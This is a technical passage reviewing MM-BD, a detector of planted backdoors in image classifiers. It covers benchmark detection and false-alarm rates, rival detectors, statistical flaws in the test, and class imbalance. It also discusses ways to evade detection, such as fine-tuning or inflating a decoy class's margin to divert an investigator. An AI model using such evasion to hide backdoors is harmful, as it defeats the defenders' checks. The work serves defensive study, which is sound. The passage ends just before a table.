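The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* tracks the amount the trigger adds throughout the process. In the original backdoored network, the largest other logit typically exceeded the target's by about 6 to 8 on clean images, and the trigger was strong enough to overcome this lead. During the repulsion stage, the trigger's contribution shrank towards zero. The first observation is consistent with the linear argument, in which the trigger must cancel the source class's lead for the network to predict the target. However, it is weak support, because any working trigger must do that, whatever the reason for its strength.

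The results have even less bearing on repetition and suppression. Yang, Xu and colleagues did not compare exactly repeated triggers with varying ones in otherwise identical attacks. They measured margins on real pictures, with and without the trigger, whereas MM-BD estimates the maximum margin over all inputs. They write that a trigger strongly suppresses the responses of other classes, but they cite earlier work for this. When they describe their own plots of the original backdoored network, they mention only the rise in the target's logit.

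## The maximum-margin detector tested on four image datasets

The plunger and deer examples involve only one or two classifiers each. The main evidence for MM-BD is a benchmark of about 600 classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained, planting backdoors in some and leaving the others clean. Their paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

### Datasets, triggers and detection rates

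| Dataset | Classes | Network | Clean classifiers passed | Detection rate, by type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 86.7% | 76.7% to 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | VGG-16 | 100% | 60% to 100% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | MobileNet | 90% | 73.3% to 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | ResNet-34 | 100% | 90% |

For most datasets, the benchmark has 30 clean classifiers and 30 backdoored ones for each type of attack. TinyImageNet has only ten clean classifiers and ten backdoored ones, because training on it takes a long time.

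The five triggers are a faint chessboard, a single brightened pixel, a blended patch and two pasted patches, one of random noise and one of a single colour. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues planted each trigger both with one source class and with all nine other classes as sources. On CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, they used only all other classes as sources, because a single class has too few images for a working backdoor. On TinyImageNet, they tested only one type of attack, a pasted noise patch with ten source classes.

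| Trigger | CIFAR-10, one source class | CIFAR-10, nine source classes | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 86.7% | 90% | 60% | 73.3% |
| Single pixel | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise patch | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One-colour patch | 76.7% | 100% | 90% | 86.7% |
| Blended patch | 86.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, MM-BD missed 23 of the 150 backdoors with one source class but only 3 of the 150 with nine. Those three backdoors all used the chessboard pattern.

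MM-BD detects six of ten chessboard attacks on CIFAR-100, according to the full results in an appendix. This is easy to overlook because Wang and colleagues' main table omits it, along with a few other attacks, and shows no CIFAR-100 detection rate below 90%. They say they chose the attacks in that table arbitrarily. With only ten classifiers, the true rate for the chessboard could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. But the chessboard also has the lowest detection rate on GTSRB, so the low figure is probably not just bad luck. Wang and colleagues describe MM-BD's performance as "largely invariant to the backdoor pattern type", which fits the other four triggers better than the chessboard.

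### False alarms and similar classes

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet matter most for the question of similar classes. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into twenty groups of five, one of which consists of maples, oaks, palms, pines and willows. TinyImageNet's classes include the plunger and the drumstick. MM-BD raised no false alarms on the 40 clean classifiers for these two datasets, though there should have been many if similar classes disturbed the maximum margin as much as Wang and colleagues expect them to disturb score B.

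This is encouraging, but the number of classes could also explain it. MM-BD fits its null distribution to 99 scores on CIFAR-100 and 199 on TinyImageNet, compared with nine on CIFAR-10. A curve fitted to nine scores can easily be wrong in the tail, which MM-BD uses to decide whether a classifier has a backdoor. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason false alarms tend to be rarer with more classes. The conference's reviewers also raised concerns about false alarms on datasets with few classes.

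The benchmark can't separate the two explanations, because the datasets with many similar classes are also the ones with many scores, and the networks differ too. GTSRB doesn't settle the matter either. It has 43 classes, including speed-limit signs that differ mainly in the number, and MM-BD flagged three of its 30 clean classifiers. That is nearly as many as the four it flagged on CIFAR-10, despite GTSRB's larger number of scores, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the uneven sizes of the GTSRB classes caused these false detections.

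A test that takes little compute would reuse the clean CIFAR-100 classifiers, repeatedly drawing ten of the hundred scores at random and running MM-BD's statistical test on those ten alone. Each margin would still be relative to all 99 other classes, so similar classes would affect the scores as before, but the fit would use nine scores, as it does on CIFAR-10. If false alarms appeared, the number of scores would explain much of their absence in the original CIFAR-100 results, whereas if none appeared, the margins themselves would explain more of it.

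The counts are also small. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 5%, the rate that MM-BD's threshold is meant to give, would raise no alarms on the ten TinyImageNet classifiers 60% of the time, and none on the 30 CIFAR-100 classifiers 21% of the time. Even the difference between four alarms on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100 could be chance. If the two sets of classifiers were equally prone to false alarms, all four would fall in the same set about 11% of the time.

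With a stricter threshold, MM-BD raises fewer false alarms but misses more backdoors. Wang and colleagues report that, across their CIFAR-10 models, it detected 91.3% of backdoors and flagged 11.3% of clean classifiers at the usual threshold of 0.05. At 0.005, it detected 82.3% and flagged no clean classifiers. A defender could use the lower threshold from the start, but would have no clean classifiers for the task to test whether it was the right choice.

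### Comparison with six other detectors

Wang and colleagues ran six other detectors on the same classifiers. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that makes the classifier assign clean pictures to a given class, and TABOR adds constraints on the patch's appearance. PT-RED, by Xiang and colleagues, searches for a small change to the pixels instead. ABS stimulates individual neurons and looks for any that push the output strongly toward one class. TND compares the changes that make the network misclassify single pictures with a change that makes it misclassify many. META trains a separate classifier on example networks with and without backdoors.

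The following averages over the ten types of CIFAR-10 attack are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Average detection rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 91.3% | 76.7% | 100% |
| TABOR | 72.0% | 26.7% | 93.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 68.7% | 33.3% | 100% |
| ABS | 67.3% | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| PT-RED | 57.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| META | 54.3% | 6.7% | 86.7% |
| TND | 32.7% | 3.3% | 83.3% |

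MM-BD's advantage is mostly in how well it detects the attacks it handles worst. PT-RED detected at least 93% of the chessboard and single-pixel attacks, which suit its search, and did better than MM-BD on the chessboard, but it found fewer than a quarter of the pasted patches. Neural Cleanse did well on pasted patches but found only about a third of the blended ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which of these detectors to use. Running PT-RED and ABS together raises the average detection rate to 86%, but the pair correctly judged only two thirds of the clean CIFAR-10 classifiers to be clean.

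The comparison seems reasonably fair to the rival methods. Wang and colleagues used the best-performing threshold for each rival but kept MM-BD's at 0.05 throughout. However, they simplified PT-RED on the larger datasets because its search over every pair of classes would take too long.

MM-BD was also faster than the others. On one graphics card, it took about 37 seconds for a GTSRB classifier and just under two minutes for CIFAR-100. ABS, the next fastest on the larger datasets, took between 1.6 and 2.5 times as long as MM-BD on each of the four datasets. The gap was widest on TinyImageNet, where MM-BD took eight minutes, Neural Cleanse about three hours and TND about fifteen hours. META took 32 hours on CIFAR-10, nearly all of it spent training the example networks. Once these are trained, META can inspect a classifier almost instantly, but each new task requires new example networks.

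Newer methods take much less than eight minutes. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* introduces a detector that uses only the final layer's weights and takes about a millisecond per network, without a graphics card.

### Less conventional attacks

Wang and colleagues also tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10 attacks that depart from the usual method of adding one fixed pattern to pictures and relabelling them. One of these, WaNet, uses a slight, smooth warping of each picture as the trigger instead of an added patch or pattern. MM-BD detected all ten WaNet attacks and eight of the ten attacks whose trigger differs from picture to picture.

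In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct and a person who looks through the training set is less likely to notice. The attacker first alters these pictures to make their genuine features harder to recognise, which makes the network rely more on the trigger.

| Share of target-class pictures poisoned | Success rate of the trigger | Attacks detected by MM-BD |
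|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

The paper doesn't specify what these poisoning rates are percentages of, but it must be the target class, because that class makes up only a tenth of the training set. Missing nine attacks at the lowest rate isn't a serious failure, since the trigger hardly works there. The second row is more worrying, because MM-BD missed four of the ten attacks, and a trigger that works two times out of three could do serious harm. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to attacks with a success rate above 80%, of which MM-BD detected at least eight in ten. Yang and colleagues also report much lower detection rates for MM-BD when the attacker poisons very little of the data.

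In an all-to-all attack, each class is the target of a backdoor from some other class. This defeats MM-BD's test, which estimates its null distribution from the classes that aren't targets, because there are none. Wang and colleagues could still separate ten such networks from ten clean ones almost perfectly by comparing their maximum margins. But this comparison requires clean networks for the same task, which the defender in their setting doesn't have.

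The fine-tuning experiment described earlier already showed that an attacker who controls training can escape detection.

The method has had mixed results on data other than images. On spoken commands, it detected all ten backdoors and flagged none of the ten clean networks. On point clouds, which represent three-dimensional objects as sets of points, it detected seven of ten backdoors and wrongly flagged two of ten clean networks.

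### Tests by other researchers

Most independent results for MM-BD come from researchers who were proposing a competing detector and had little reason to get the best performance from MM-BD. However, these results cover many more networks and attacks than the original benchmark.

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2024), trained 160 clean networks and 160 networks backdoored with eight kinds of attack for each of five datasets. Half the networks are clean, so guessing would be 50% accurate. They then repeated this with adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool with small pixel changes by training it on pictures altered slightly to mislead it. The figures below are MM-BD's accuracy for ResNet-18 networks with one target class.

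| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 85.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.3% | 57.8% |
| GTSRB | 79.6% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 74.0% |
| PubFig (faces of public figures) | 65.7% | 48.3% |
| Average | 79.3% | 62.1% |

MM-BD scored 17 percentage points lower on average when the classifiers were adversarially trained. Mirzaei and colleagues say that most of the signs earlier detectors rely on no longer hold in such networks. Their own method, which can use a few clean images, scored only about three points lower.

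The results for the individual datasets give mixed evidence about how similar classes affect MM-BD. It did best on CIFAR-100, where it beat every other detector on ordinary networks, including the one that Mirzaei and colleagues propose. That agrees with the original benchmark. It did worst on PubFig, where every class is a human face and the classes are presumably more alike than in the other datasets. However, the accuracy figures combine missed backdoors with false alarms, so they don't show whether MM-BD's errors on PubFig were false alarms. Several other detectors also did worst on PubFig, so the difficulty may have little to do with margins.

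With all-to-all attacks, MM-BD's average accuracy on ordinary networks fell to 48.7%, no better than guessing, as its design would suggest. Mirzaei and colleagues also ran it on TrojAI, a set of backdoor detection challenges from the US research agency IARPA. MM-BD scored 69% and 73% in the first two rounds and between 51% and 56% in the four later rounds they tested. It was much faster than most of the other detectors on TrojAI, but K-Arm, which searches for small triggers, was more accurate in all five rounds where both have results.

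The choice of network architecture may matter as much as the attack. *ArcGen* (2025) compares MM-BD across architectures using the same type of attack, a simple pasted patch. It reports the AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Network | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
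|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ResNet18 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Three vision transformers | not tested | not tested | 0.47 to 0.53 |

On ResNet18, the architecture that Wang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, MM-BD does about as well as their results suggest. On EfficientNetB0 it does no better than guessing for two of the three datasets, and the same is true of all three vision transformers, a newer design that many current image classifiers use. *ArcGen* doesn't investigate why. The target class may have no unusual margin in these networks, or MM-BD's search from random noise may fail to find it. Someone who knows the trigger could check by adding it to clean pictures and measuring the target class's margin. If that margin were larger than any MM-BD had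 found, the search had missed it.

Results on GTSRB are especially inconsistent. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tests whether detectors identify the right target class when a fifth of the training set is poisoned. MM-BD, which uses no clean data, scored 80.0% overall, close to the 86.7% for the paper's own method. But on GTSRB it identified the right class in at most half the cases, and for some architectures in none. Wang and colleagues had detected between 73% and 100% of GTSRB backdoors with far less poisoning. The heavier poisoning should have made detection easier, because it left the target class with about 28% of the training data, and an oversized class can have an inflated margin even without a backdoor. The low GTSRB figures are therefore hard to attribute to a weak attack. The similarity among road signs may be a cause, but the test doesn't isolate its effect.

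*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* has the largest benchmark, with more than 5,000 backdoored networks, 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger. It reports that existing data-free detectors, among which it counts MM-BD, found fewer than 64.08% of the backdoors, and that its own method found 97.17% and raised false alarms on 0.95% of clean networks.

MM-BD also faced a hard set of attacks in the Rayan AI Contest, where it reached 60% accuracy. *No Trust Issues Here* reports that the contest allowed attackers to influence training and to use triggers that kept the labels correct or changed from image to image. Wang and colleagues had reported good results on roughly the same less conventional attacks, at least when the trigger worked reliably.

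Some backdoors have no fixed trigger. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, planted backdoors by adding a whole category of unrelated pictures to one class. In one network, for example, pictures of fruit and vegetables activate the horse class. The researchers tested K-Arm and TND, but not MM-BD, on CIFAR-10 networks. They scored each detector by adding the share of backdoors it caught to the share of clean networks it classified as clean and subtracting one, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. K-Arm scored 0.36 on ordinary networks and about 0 on adversarially trained ones. TND scored 0 on both because it classified every network as clean.

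It is hard to predict how well MM-BD would detect these backdoors. Pictures of fruit and vegetables vary about as much as genuine pictures of horses do, so Wang and colleagues' argument, which relies on the trigger always being the same, gives no reason to expect an unusual margin. But Berta and colleagues found that networks often assigned unrelated pictures of all kinds to the poisoned class, well beyond the category the attacker had added. A search that starts from random noise might find a large margin for such a class. However, they also found that clean networks assign many more unrelated pictures to some classes than to others, so a class that receives many isn't necessarily the target of a backdoor.

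## Clean classifiers that the maximum-margin detector still flags

MM-BD flags a classifier when its top score is far too high for the distribution fitted to the other scores. A clean classifier can fail this test even if none of its classes look alike, either because the fitted distribution is wrong or because a class that is not a backdoor target has an unusually large margin.

### Nine scores for one curve

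On CIFAR-10, MM-BD flagged more than twice as many clean classifiers as its threshold of 0.05 is meant to allow. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the null distribution, which is estimated from only nine scores. They also report results at lower thresholds.

| Threshold | Clean classifiers flagged | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
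| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.02 reduced the detection rate by 3.3 percentage points and prevented no false alarms. The 11.3% can't refer to the benchmark's 30 clean classifiers alone, because 11.3% of 30 isn't a whole number. MM-BD flagged four of those 30, or 13.3%.

Part of the excess comes from the $p$-value. If a clean classifier's $K$ scores are independent draws from the distribution $H_0$, the largest is at or below $r$ with probability $H_0(r)^K$. MM-BD's formula uses the exponent $K-1$, which would be correct for the largest of $K-1$ scores. As a result, $p$ is not quite uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a clean classifier, although Wang and colleagues write that it is, and the false alarm rate is higher than the threshold.

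The effect of the exponent is small. The calculations that follow are arithmetic and do not come from the paper. With ten classes and a perfectly known curve, $p$ falls below 0.05 with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{10/9} \approx 0.055$$

The false alarm rate is therefore about 5.5% instead of 5%.

Leaving out the top score matters more, because in a clean classifier that score is legitimate. Without it, the fitted tail is too short, and the top score looks more unusual than it is.

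Suppose that a clean classifier's ten scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The highest of the ten averages 2.93, so the other nine average only 0.79. A defender who fits an exponential curve to those nine gets an alarm whenever the top score is more than 5.17 times their mean, which happens 16.8% of the time. Most of the excess over the intended rate arises because nine scores give only a rough estimate of the mean. If the defender instead fitted the curve to nine fresh scores from the same distribution, without leaving out the highest, the rate would still be about 13%.

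| Number of classes | False alarms if the curve is known | False alarms if the defender fits it without the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 16.8% |
| 43 | 5.1% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 6.0% |

MM-BD fits a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters to estimate, and this can raise the false alarm rate further. If the scores are tightly bunched, the Gamma distribution is close to normal, and estimating its mean and standard deviation from the nine lowest of ten scores gives a false alarm rate above 20%. Four alarms among 30 CIFAR-10 classifiers are unsurprising under either calculation.

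The number of classes could therefore explain much of the difference between CIFAR-10 and the datasets with 100 or 200 classes, whatever effect similar classes have on the margins.

A defender could correct for this without any clean classifiers by simulating sets of ten innocent scores and choosing a threshold that flags 5% of the sets. In the exponential example, that threshold is about 0.0066. But the correction assumes that all innocent scores come from one distribution, which is not true of a mixture of isolated and neighbouring classes.

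Some evidence also suggests that correcting the exponent alone doesn't help much. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, adapted MM-BD to networks whose neurons exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values. Their formula has the exponent $K$, yet in their main results the detector flagged four of 30 clean networks, the same share as on CIFAR-10. One of the four was trained on a dataset with about 100 classes, so false alarms can occur even when there are many classes.

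Li and colleagues also tried lower thresholds. On one dataset, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.02 cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 10% without missing any more backdoors. On another, the same change lowered detection from 100% to 95% and left the false alarm rate at 20%. Each dataset had only ten clean networks, so the drop from 20% to 10% reflects a single network.

### Uneven class sizes

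A classifier trained on many more pictures of one class than of the others can become overconfident about that class. To test whether this makes MM-BD flag clean classifiers, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures from each of nine classes and a larger, varying number of trucks. They trained some in the usual way and others with reweighted sampling, which draws pictures from small classes more often so that all classes appear about equally often in training. They conclude that MM-BD tolerates moderate imbalance but raises false alarms when the imbalance is severe.

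Wang and colleagues note that reweighted sampling is common in practice, so the problem may be rarer than the raw class sizes suggest. But reweighting repeats pictures from the small classes without adding variety. If there are five truck pictures for every ship picture, the network trains on each ship picture five times as often as each truck picture. Wang and colleagues attribute the large margin of a backdoor's target class to repetition, so heavy reweighting might inflate the margins of the small classes instead.

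They suspect the same cause for the false alarms on German traffic signs, where the false alarm rate is a little unclear. The main results imply that the detector flagged three of 30 clean classifiers (10%), but an appendix lists three of 20, which would make the rate 15%.

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), which proposes a different detector, claims that clean classifiers trained on imbalanced data will easily set off MM-BD, but it reports no test of MM-BD to support this. It does test its own detector's score on classifiers for photographed house numbers, 20 trained on 3,000 pictures per class and 20 with an extra 4,400 pictures in one class. The average score was 0.445 for the balanced group and 0.429 for the imbalanced group, which is not a significant difference. However, the larger class was only about two and a half times the size of the others, so the result is weak evidence about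 severe imbalance.

An owner may recognise class imbalance by its effect on accuracy. In their follow-up work on overfitting, Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on data in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. Accuracy on a balanced test set was 73.4%, compared with 87.8% at a ratio of ten to one and 93.2% after training on the full, balanced data. A successful backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so poor accuracy on the rarer classes would suggest that imbalance, rather than a backdoor, caused the alarm.

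The check should cover each class separately. When Wang and colleagues trained on the imbalanced data for 1,000 passes instead of 200, overall accuracy rose to 75.1%, but accuracy on the two rarest classes fell. The check also requires labelled pictures, which MM-BD was designed not to need. Finding an imbalance doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the training set could be both imbalanced and poisoned. *RPP* (2026) reports that as imbalance grows, backdoor attacks become more effective and existing defences less effective. Its remedy looks for poisoned examples before training, so it can't help someone who has only the finished classifier.

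The follow-up distinguishes overfitting caused by imbalance from overfitting caused by a backdoor, but its remedies for both limit the maximum margins. The evidence that limiting margins helps with imbalance is mixed. Wang and colleagues capped the activations of the imbalanced classifier, choosing caps that improved its predictions on a few clean pictures and lowered its maximum margins. Accuracy rose to about 81%. When they chose the caps without penalizing large margins, accuracy still reached 80.1%. The penalty did shift some accuracy from the most common class to the rarest, so large margins may be part of the problem, but most of the overall improvement didn't depend on limiting them.

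### A clean classifier trained to have one large margin

Wang and colleagues also made a clean classifier fail on purpose. They trained it on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 pictures with the loss

$$\text{cross-entropy} - \beta \, C_{\text{truck}}$$

where $C_{\text{truck}}$ is the maximum margin of the truck class and $\beta$ is $10^{-5}$. Training could therefore lower the loss by raising that margin. The classifier's accuracy was 91.4%, about the same as without the extra term, so an accuracy check would show nothing wrong. MM-BD reported a backdoor with a $p$-value of $1.2 \times 10^{-11}$. That is smaller than the $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ it gave for a real backdoor in the experiment with equal class sizes.

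A tiny $p$-value is thus strong evidence that the margin is an outlier, but how strongly it suggests a backdoor depends on what else could have produced that margin. Wang and colleagues reply that an honest developer would have no reason to train with this loss. That seems right, and we can't infer from a single artificial classifier how often ordinary training produces such a margin.

A dishonest developer might inflate one class's margin to divert attention from a backdoor that targets another, though. If the backdoor's target is deer and the developer makes the truck margin the largest, MM-BD would leave out only the truck score and fit its curve to the rest, including the deer score. Any alarm would then name truck as the target, and an investigator who looked for a trigger leading to trucks might find nothing and dismiss the alarm. The stronger evasion attack that Wang and colleagues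 tested also exploits the way MM-BD compares classes, by raising the margins of all the non-target classes.

### Triggers that nobody planted

On point clouds, MM-BD flagged two of ten clean classifiers. If the false-positive rate were really 5%, the probability of two or more false alarms would be about 9%. It would be greater at the higher false-positive rates that a badly fitted curve can produce.

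Wang and colleagues suggest a different explanation. Earlier research on point clouds found that even a clean classifier can misclassify many different objects when the same pattern is added to them. They call this pattern an intrinsic backdoor. It works like a planted trigger, but the network learned it from genuine examples. This could also explain why MM-BD missed three of the ten planted backdoors, since non-target classes with large margins would widen the null distribution and make the target class harder to detect. Wang and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility, which they could test by searching the flagged classifiers for such a pattern and checking whether it causes misclassification into the flagged class.

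An intrinsic backdoor can arise when members of a class share a feature that hardly varies. Li and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier whose intended task is to detect a particular trigger. It should respond to that trigger every time, so a detector that looks for the effects of a repeated pattern will flag it. They observed a similar problem with simple handwritten digits, where a few pixels are enough for a confident prediction.

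Their detector could not separate planted from intrinsic backdoors by the size of the margin alone. They reached up to 97% accuracy on the digits by adjusting the number of starting points and search steps, and they suggest that how fast the search raises the margin may differ between the two kinds. But they chose the settings by trying many combinations on networks whose status they knew, which a defender with one unfamiliar classifier can't do.

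A better curve would not help with this cause of false alarms. The flagged class has a large margin for much the same reason as a real target, except that no one intended it.

### When every class is a target

The null distribution can also cause MM-BD to miss an attack. In an all-to-all attack, MM-BD can only test whether one target has an unusually large margin compared with the other targets, and there is usually no reason to expect that one will.

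If the defender multiplies every score by three, the fitted Gamma distribution stretches by the same factor and $p$ stays the same. So an attack that tripled every class's maximum margin would not change the test's result, however large the margins became.

Wang and colleagues could still use the margins themselves to separate networks with all-to-all backdoors from clean ones. The area under their detection curve, measured only up to a false-positive rate of 25%, was 0.247 out of a possible 0.25. Li and colleagues found a weaker separation in spiking networks, with an area of 0.84 under the full curve, although their attack worked only 64% of the time.

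Attacks with fewer targets are also difficult for MM-BD to detect. With two targets, it leaves one target's score out of the fit but includes the other's, which lengthens the fitted tail and makes the first score look less unusual.

### Certified detection

MM-BD has these difficulties because it compares a classifier's classes only with each other. In *CBD*, Xiang and colleagues instead compare the suspect classifier with several clean "shadow models", which the defender trains on a small set of clean, labelled pictures. These models are too inaccurate to replace the suspect classifier, but they provide reference scores.

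The score, called the local dominant probability, is a single number per classifier. The defender takes one correctly classified picture from each class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times, and records the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to each class. The defender then averages each class's share over all the pictures, and the score is the largest average. If noise rarely changes the label, the averages are about equal, so the score with ten classes is about 0.1. A backdoor with a faint but robust trigger raises the score, because every clean picture lies close to a region that the classifier assigns to the target class, and noise moves some of the copies into that region.

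Conformal prediction decides whether to flag a suspect by ranking its score among those of the shadow models, without fitting a curve to them. With 100 shadow models and a threshold of 0.05, the detector raises an alarm if the suspect scores higher than at least 95 of them. If a clean suspect's score comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, and six of those lead to an alarm. The false alarm rate is therefore 6/101, or 5.9%, and it approaches 5% as the number of shadow models grows. With ten shadow models, it is 1/11, or 9.1%.

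The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The shadow models' scores must be independent draws from one distribution, and a clean classifier of the kind under inspection must tend to score no higher than they do. Xiang and colleagues argue that the second assumption usually holds because the shadow models are trained on less data, which tends to raise their scores. Their measurements on four datasets support this. A supplier could still train a clean classifier in an unusual way that gives it a higher score, and the bound would not cover that case. The false-alarm rate also varies with the shadow models used, so an unlucky set can produce more false alarms than the average.

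The detector can miss backdoors if a few shadow models have very high scores, so Xiang and colleagues allow the defender to discard some of the highest. This weakens the guarantee. For a large number of shadow models, the bound is

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\beta$$

where $\alpha$ is the threshold and $\beta$ is the share of scores discarded. At a threshold of 0.05, discarding a fifth raises it to 24%. The experiments show that this is a real cost. On 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers, the detector raised no false alarms with all the scores, 20% after discarding a tenth and 25% after discarding a fifth. Average detection across three datasets rose from 77.2% with all the scores to 88.9% with a fifth discarded. On the other two datasets, neither setting caused any false alarms.

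"Certified" also refers to a guarantee that the detector will catch certain attacks. Let $\Delta$ be the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the chosen pictures, measured as the length of the vector of pixel changes. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise, $s$ the score above which the detector raises an alarm, and $\pi$ the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that still go to the target. Detection is certain if

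$$\Delta < \sigma \left[ \Phi^{-1}(1-s) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi) \right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, if $\sigma$ is 1, $s$ is 0.4 and $\pi$ is 0.9, the guarantee covers every trigger with $\Delta$ below about 1.53. Pasted patches usually change the pixels too much to qualify. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covered at most 25% of them, although the detector caught up to 75%.

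MM-BD has no comparable guarantee of either kind, but it needs neither labelled pictures nor shadow models. *CBD* needs only the suspect classifier's predictions, not its gradients, though the shadow models should have the same architecture as the suspect. It doesn't address all-to-all attacks, because it excludes attacks with several triggers or targets. Xiang and colleagues also report that it can't detect WaNet, the warping attack that MM-BD detected ten times out of ten on CIFAR-10.

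A defender with shadow models could rank MM-BD's $p$-values in the same way. The shadow models would share the suspect's classes, including plungers and drumsticks, so the ranking could account for isolated classes as well as a badly fitted curve. But the bound on false alarms would still hold only if clean classifiers trained on more data had margins no more extreme than those of the shadow models. Xiang and colleagues expect this of their own score on the grounds that less training makes predictions less stable under noise, but that reasoning doesn't obviously apply to margins.

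## Similar classes in detectors that reconstruct the trigger

Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, two of the detectors compared with MM-BD in the benchmark, try to reconstruct the trigger and treat an unusually small one as the sign of a backdoor. But when two classes closely resemble each other, a small change may be enough to switch the classifier's output from one to the other even without a backdoor.

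### Searching by class or by pair

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger by a pattern $v$ and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered picture is

$$x' = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot v$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel keeps its value where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's value where the mask is 1. For each class, the defender gathers clean pictures of all the other classes and adjusts $m$ and $v$ until most of these pictures go to that class, while keeping the sum of the mask small. That sum is the class's score. The detector measures how far each score lies from the median, in units of the typical deviation, and reports a backdoor if a class is more than 2 units below it.

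PT-RED, the detector of Xiang and colleagues, runs a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. It adds a change $v$ to the source pictures, starting at zero and taking small steps that raise the target's average probability. It stops when the classifier assigns 80% of the source pictures to the target. The score is one divided by the size of $v$, so a small change gives a high score.

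Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, nine of which end in any given target class. A backdoor could therefore account for up to nine pairs, so PT-RED fits its Gamma distribution to the 81 lowest scores. It treats these scores as the lower part of the full distribution, which allows for the missing upper tail, unlike MM-BD's simpler fit.

Searching by pair is slow. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) reports that Neural Cleanse, which runs one search per class, took 44 seconds on a ten-class digit classifier and 557 seconds on a traffic sign classifier with 43 classes. Those 43 classes form 1,806 ordered pairs. If each pair took as long as one of the 43 searches, searching them all would take about six and a half hours. A search that uses pictures of only one class should be somewhat quicker, though.

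This is worth doing because a backdoor may have only one source class. Xiang and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers so that a faint trigger made them label automobiles as trucks. With its default settings, Neural Cleanse detected 9 of 25 backdoors with a four-pixel trigger and 4 of 25 with a pattern spread over the whole image. Every version of PT-RED detected at least 23 of 25 in both groups. When the image-wide pattern worked on all nine non-target classes, Neural Cleanse detected all 25.

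### Cats, dogs and trucks

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "natural trigger" for a pattern that activates an intrinsic backdoor. In its example, a clean ImageNet classifier labels 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another small bird, when a patch of 25 by 25 pixels is placed in the corner of the picture. The patch contains what look like a junco's eyes and beak.

An invented example shows why the type of search matters. The cat, dog and truck classes are three points on a plane, with cat and dog 2 units apart and truck 10 units from each. Every picture lies at its class's point, and the classifier picks the nearest point. To make the classifier pick a target class, a change must then move a picture just over halfway to that class's point.

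| Search | Smallest change |
|---|---|
| Cat to dog, or dog to cat | 1.00 |
| Truck to cat or dog, or either of them to truck | 5.00 |
| Both other classes to cat | 5.03 |
| Both other classes to dog | 5.03 |
| Both other classes to truck | 5.03 |

Cat and dog look like a backdoor to a detector that searches for a trigger between each pair of classes. If the detector instead searches for one trigger per target class, cat, dog and truck all score the same, because a change that turns cats into dogs must also turn trucks into dogs, and the trucks determine its size. A class close to all the others can still look like a backdoor, because a small change is enough to reach it even when the search covers every source class at once.

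A pairwise search is most likely to raise a false alarm when one close pair sits among otherwise distinct classes, because that pair is the outlier. If many pairs are close, small changes are common and none is an outlier. The opposite mix was risky under score B, where the outlier was the isolated class.

Real measurements show much the same thing. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the later version of the work on natural triggers, lists the size of the smallest trigger found for each of the 90 ordered class pairs in two CIFAR-10 classifiers. One classifier is clean, and the other has a backdoor that makes it classify automobiles as airplanes. The averages below are calculated from those lists.

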